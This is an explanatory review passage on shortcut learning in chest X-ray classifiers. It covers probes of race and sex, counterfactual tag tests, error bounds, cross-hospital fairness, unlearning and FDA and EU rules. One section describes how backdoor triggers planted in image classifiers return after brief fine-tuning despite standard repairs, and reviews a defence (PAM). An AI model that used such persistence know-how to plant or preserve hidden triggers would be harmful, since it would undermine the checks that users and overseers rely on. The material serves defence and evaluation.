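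*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem with patients' race and sex. An earlier study had trained probes to recognise race from the features of disease classifiers, and concluded that such classifiers were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert, but also tested networks that could not have learned any connection between race and disease.

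The table shows how well the probes distinguished each racial group from the other two, measured by AUC.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to find disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to find disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

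The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, but its features predicted race about as well as the disease classifiers' features did. Even random weights preserved some of this information. The results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for the ImageNet network and for disease classifiers trained on all patients or on men only.

A probe result needs a baseline. If a probe identifies a hospital with 95% accuracy from a medical model's features, the team should run the same probe on a network that never trained on that hospital's images. The same applies to the pathology models whose features revealed the medical centre.

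Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease classifier used race or sex. They trained another network to predict race, sex and disease together. Its AUC was higher than the probes' by an average of 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex, but it was no better at finding disease. When they plotted the main directions of variation in its features, the direction that best separated sick from healthy patients differed from those that best separated the sexes or racial groups.

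The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease classifier used race, but they warn that their plots could miss weak effects. Some statistical tests suggested a link between race and the model's scores. The study shows convincingly that a model doesn't necessarily use race just because a probe can predict race from its features, but it doesn't rule out that these classifiers used race.

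If another team later adds a new last layer, that layer can still use any shortcut information left in the features. A developer who releases a foundation model for many tasks therefore has more reason to remove this information from the features than a hospital that will use one finished classifier.

### Measuring use with a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test measures a model's use of the shortcut more directly, because it changes only the tag in the image. It needs a control, since an unfamiliar object can also affect a model that has no shortcut. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs of each animal had a watermark. For networks that had learned the watermark as a shortcut, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

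The direction in which the scores change helps to show whether a shortcut or an unfamiliar object caused the change. A shortcut should push most scores towards the same diagnosis, while an unfamiliar object may push them either way.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that tests of a model's predictions can miss a dangerous component. The attention head that favoured the corner of COVID-19 X-rays did the same on 158 of 200 images from the NIH, yet switching it off had no specific effect on the two classifiers they tested. They consider such heads a hidden risk when a model moves to a hospital that prints different text on its images. Since this risk concerns future predictions, a team could test for it by adding the new hospital's text to X-rays and checking whether the diagnoses change.

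Some features are hard to test this way. A team can paste a tag onto an X-ray, but it can't change the patient's apparent sex or race without altering anatomy throughout the image.

### How many images are enough

Suppose a hospital pastes the tag onto X-rays from 100 different healthy patients, and the repaired model still calls every one healthy. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent images is

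(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The hospital can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below 2.95%, or about 3%. Among 10,000 similar patients with the tag, a 3% rate would mean 300 false positives.

A useful approximation is that no failures in n images gives an upper limit of about 3/n.

| Images tested | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
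| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the images are independent and typical of the patients the model will be used on. Ten X-rays of the same patient provide much less evidence than X-rays of ten patients. The limit applies only to the tag tested, so a different font or position may need its own test. The hospital should test sick patients separately, because a tag that causes no false positives could still make the model miss disease.

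The hospital should also report the average change in score, because a count of changed diagnoses can miss a smaller effect.

### Why groups can have different error rates

Worst-group accuracy measures the harm from a shortcut in real patients, without any edited images. But a difference between groups can have other causes. Glocker and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that 20% of patients with an abnormal X-ray would wrongly receive the label "no finding". Among Black patients, this error rate was about three percentage points higher on CheXpert and five points higher on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston.

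The racial groups also differed in age and disease prevalence. When the researchers resampled the test images to even out these differences, the gap in "no finding" errors disappeared on CheXpert and became small on MIMIC-CXR. The classifiers had not changed, so much of the original gap came from the make-up of the test set.

After resampling, the classifiers still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients, and on CheXpert their AUC for this group was also lower. Errors in the original diagnoses could contribute to such a gap, and resampling can't correct them.

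When a hospital compares a model's errors on X-rays with and without a tag, other differences between the patients can distort the result. If the tag comes from a portable scanner, the tagged patients are probably sicker and may have blurrier images. Before attributing the errors to the tag, the hospital should compare patients of similar age and severity, or paste the tag onto other patients' X-rays.

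### Whether a correction works at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that treat groups equally at one hospital also do so elsewhere. They trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR, starting from ImageNet weights. The models covered every combination of

- four tasks: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and "no finding"
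- four patient characteristics: age, race, sex, and race and sex together
- six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and two kinds of adversarial removal
- 12 choices of training settings, each repeated three times.

The researchers measured fairness as the difference between two groups in how often a model missed disease. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

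At the original hospital, the corrections worked well. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But some tasks involved a tradeoff. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their probabilities matched the true rates.

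The improvements often did not carry over to the other collections. A model's overall AUC at the original hospital predicted its AUC elsewhere well, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and characteristic, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to negative values such as −0.50 (collapsed lung, by race and sex combined).

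A new hospital's images can change a model's error rate more for one group than for another. One model trained on CheXpert had almost equal error rates for women and men in the "no finding" task. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. Testing on CheXpert alone would not have revealed this gap.

Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model without any images from the new hospital, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap on the outside images. The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate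 the certainty because they appear to come from counting 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations.

These results are compatible with Glocker and colleagues', although both studies used the same kind of probe to measure the information in the features. A successful probe on one model doesn't show that the model uses the information, but across many models trained for the same task, those with more of the information may still tend to use it more. In Yang and colleagues' data, the correlation between the probe's AUC and the fairness gap was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. A hospital could therefore use a probe to help choose between several candidate models, but not to certify any of them.

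The experiment is limited as evidence about inherited shortcuts because the models were pre-trained on photographs and only learned to link patient groups with disease from MIMIC-CXR. Age and sex can also be legitimate evidence for some diseases, whereas a hospital tag never is. But a repair that targets tags probably also needs testing again at each new hospital, even if it passed every test at the first.

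DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 results suggest that external validation can miss a cue that the training and test hospitals share. The test is more informative when the test hospital also records the suspected feature and reports accuracy separately for images with and without it.

### When removed behaviour returns

A model can pass all these tests and still regain the shortcut the next time it is fine-tuned. Min, Qin and colleagues tested this with planted triggers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They repaired image classifiers with several standard methods, most of which used only clean images. After the repairs, the classifiers assigned very few of the images with the trigger to the trigger's label.

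The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the repaired models on a small set of images, a few of which contained the trigger. The trigger quickly started working again, and its average success rate rose to roughly 82% and 85% for two of the best repair methods, one based on pruning and the other on fine-tuning. The rate stayed low in models that had never learned the trigger but received the same fine-tuning, so the repaired models must have kept something that made relearning easier.

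Min and colleagues found one repair that lasted. After they fine-tuned the models on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the attack's success rate stayed low. They call this repair unrealistic because a defender rarely knows the attacker's trigger. But a hospital that knows which tag causes the shortcut can do the equivalent by balancing that tag across its own X-rays. The result supports balancing as a remedy for known shortcuts, though natural cues may be harder to reproduce than triggers.

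For unknown triggers, the researchers developed path-aware minimisation (PAM). It first uses an existing method to reconstruct an approximate trigger, then trains on images with that trigger and the correct labels. At each step, it calculates the gradient for a model slightly closer to the original one:

θ + ρ · (θ_old − θ) / ‖θ_old − θ‖

Here θ is the current weights, θ_old is the original weights, and ρ is the distance between the current model and the model used to compute the gradient. The model used for the gradient is closer to the original and the trigger affects it more, so the gradient keeps pushing the weights away from the original even after the trigger has stopped affecting the current model.

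The table shows the trigger's average success rate in percent for ResNet-18 when 5% of the original training images had the trigger. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and repair | Before repair | After repair | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real trigger with correct labels | 99.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PAM | 99.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, real trigger with correct labels | 98.6 | under 0.1 | 0.9 |
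| Tiny-ImageNet, PAM | 98.6 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

PAM was much more durable than the standard repairs but less durable than training with the real trigger. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% after further fine-tuning on all the datasets, but its results for Tiny-ImageNet contradict this. PAM also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.6% to 92.7%.

Min and colleagues also examined models on the straight line between the original and repaired weights. An error barrier separated every repaired model from the original, but the trigger could still return in most of them. This weakens the case for treating a barrier, which Lubana and colleagues' method deliberately creates, as proof of lasting removal. A better guide was how far the trigger's success rate stayed low when moving from the repaired model towards the original. With most repairs, the rate passed 20% somewhere in the half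 of the line nearer the original. After training with the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until the original's weights made up about 80% of the blend.

Even without an attacker, a hospital could restore the shortcut by later updating the model with X-rays in which the tag happens to match the diagnosis. Any model might learn a shortcut from such data, so a fair test compares the repaired model with one that never had it. If the repaired model learns to rely on the tag much faster, the original repair was incomplete.

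### What remains after unlearning a category

Research on machine unlearning has found a similar gap between a model's answers and its features. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget whole categories, then trained linear probes to recognise those categories from the classifiers' features. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten category for models that had to forget only one.

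| Model | Model's own answers, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the category | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 |

After unlearning with SalUn, the CIFAR-10 model never predicted the forgotten category, but a probe on its features could still identify that category almost as well as before. Gao and colleagues explain that several unlearning methods mainly change the last layer, so its weights for the forgotten category no longer match the features. They propose tying each category's weights to the average of its features, which forces unlearning to change the features too.

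These figures also need to be compared with those for a network retrained without the category. On CIFAR-10, a probe using the retrained network's features recognised the category 77.4% of the time, even though the network had never seen it. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network did better than the original, so features learned from 99 other categories can evidently distinguish a new one too. SalUn's 92.6% on CIFAR-10 is a sign of incomplete removal because it is well above the 77.4% baseline, while SCRUB's 74.8% is slightly below it and is not.

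Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned networks with ten networks retrained without the forgotten category. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y contain two networks' features for the same images, and XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of images is in the first network. A CKA of 1 means the two networks have the same pattern of similarities. On images of the forgotten category, another retrained network had an average CKA of 0.80 with the ten retrained networks. SCRUB reduced accuracy on the category to zero, but its CKA was 0.52, lower than the original network's 0.58. The best method tested reached 0.63.

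Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned networks on a few of the forgotten images and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 90% accuracy. They report that the differences between the unlearned and retrained networks made the forgotten information easier to recover. They caution that a result within the range of the retrained networks would not prove complete forgetting.

Weaker tests of recovery can be misleading. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) includes a test that retrains only the last layer on the remaining categories. The new layer gets no labels for the forgotten category and should never predict it, so passing this test is little evidence that the features have been removed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can learn from real labelled images from what someone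 can recover with only the released model and synthetic inputs. For a hospital, the probe is usually more relevant, since later users of the model will have real X-rays.

All these experiments removed categories rather than shortcuts. A network should stop predicting "cat" once that category is removed, but it should still detect pneumonia in tagged patients after losing a tag shortcut. To test whether the removal lasts, a hospital could fine-tune a copy of the repaired model the way it expects to update the real one, then repeat the counterfactual test and the check on each patient group.

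### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment.

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that developers describe their training and test data and report performance for relevant groups of patients. It also recommends that developers who used a pre-trained model identify the pre-training dataset and explain where the model came from. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

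In December 2024, the FDA finalised separate guidance on planned changes to AI devices. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future updates, their risks and how the developer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those updates without a new application. Because fine-tuning can restore a shortcut, a sensible plan would include repeating the counterfactual test after every update.

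The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or safety and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Their technical documentation must explain how they used or modified any third-party pre-trained systems.

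These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The American and European texts address inherited behaviour only indirectly, through documentation, data quality and bias. Neither sets a specific test for a shortcut that survives fine-tuning. Documentation is also of limited use if the supplier has not disclosed the model's pre-training data. The AI Act requires many suppliers to agree in writing to give developers the information and technical access they need, but it exempts most components released under free and open-source licences. A hospital or company that builds on an openly available medical model may therefore have to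 find inherited shortcuts through its own tests.
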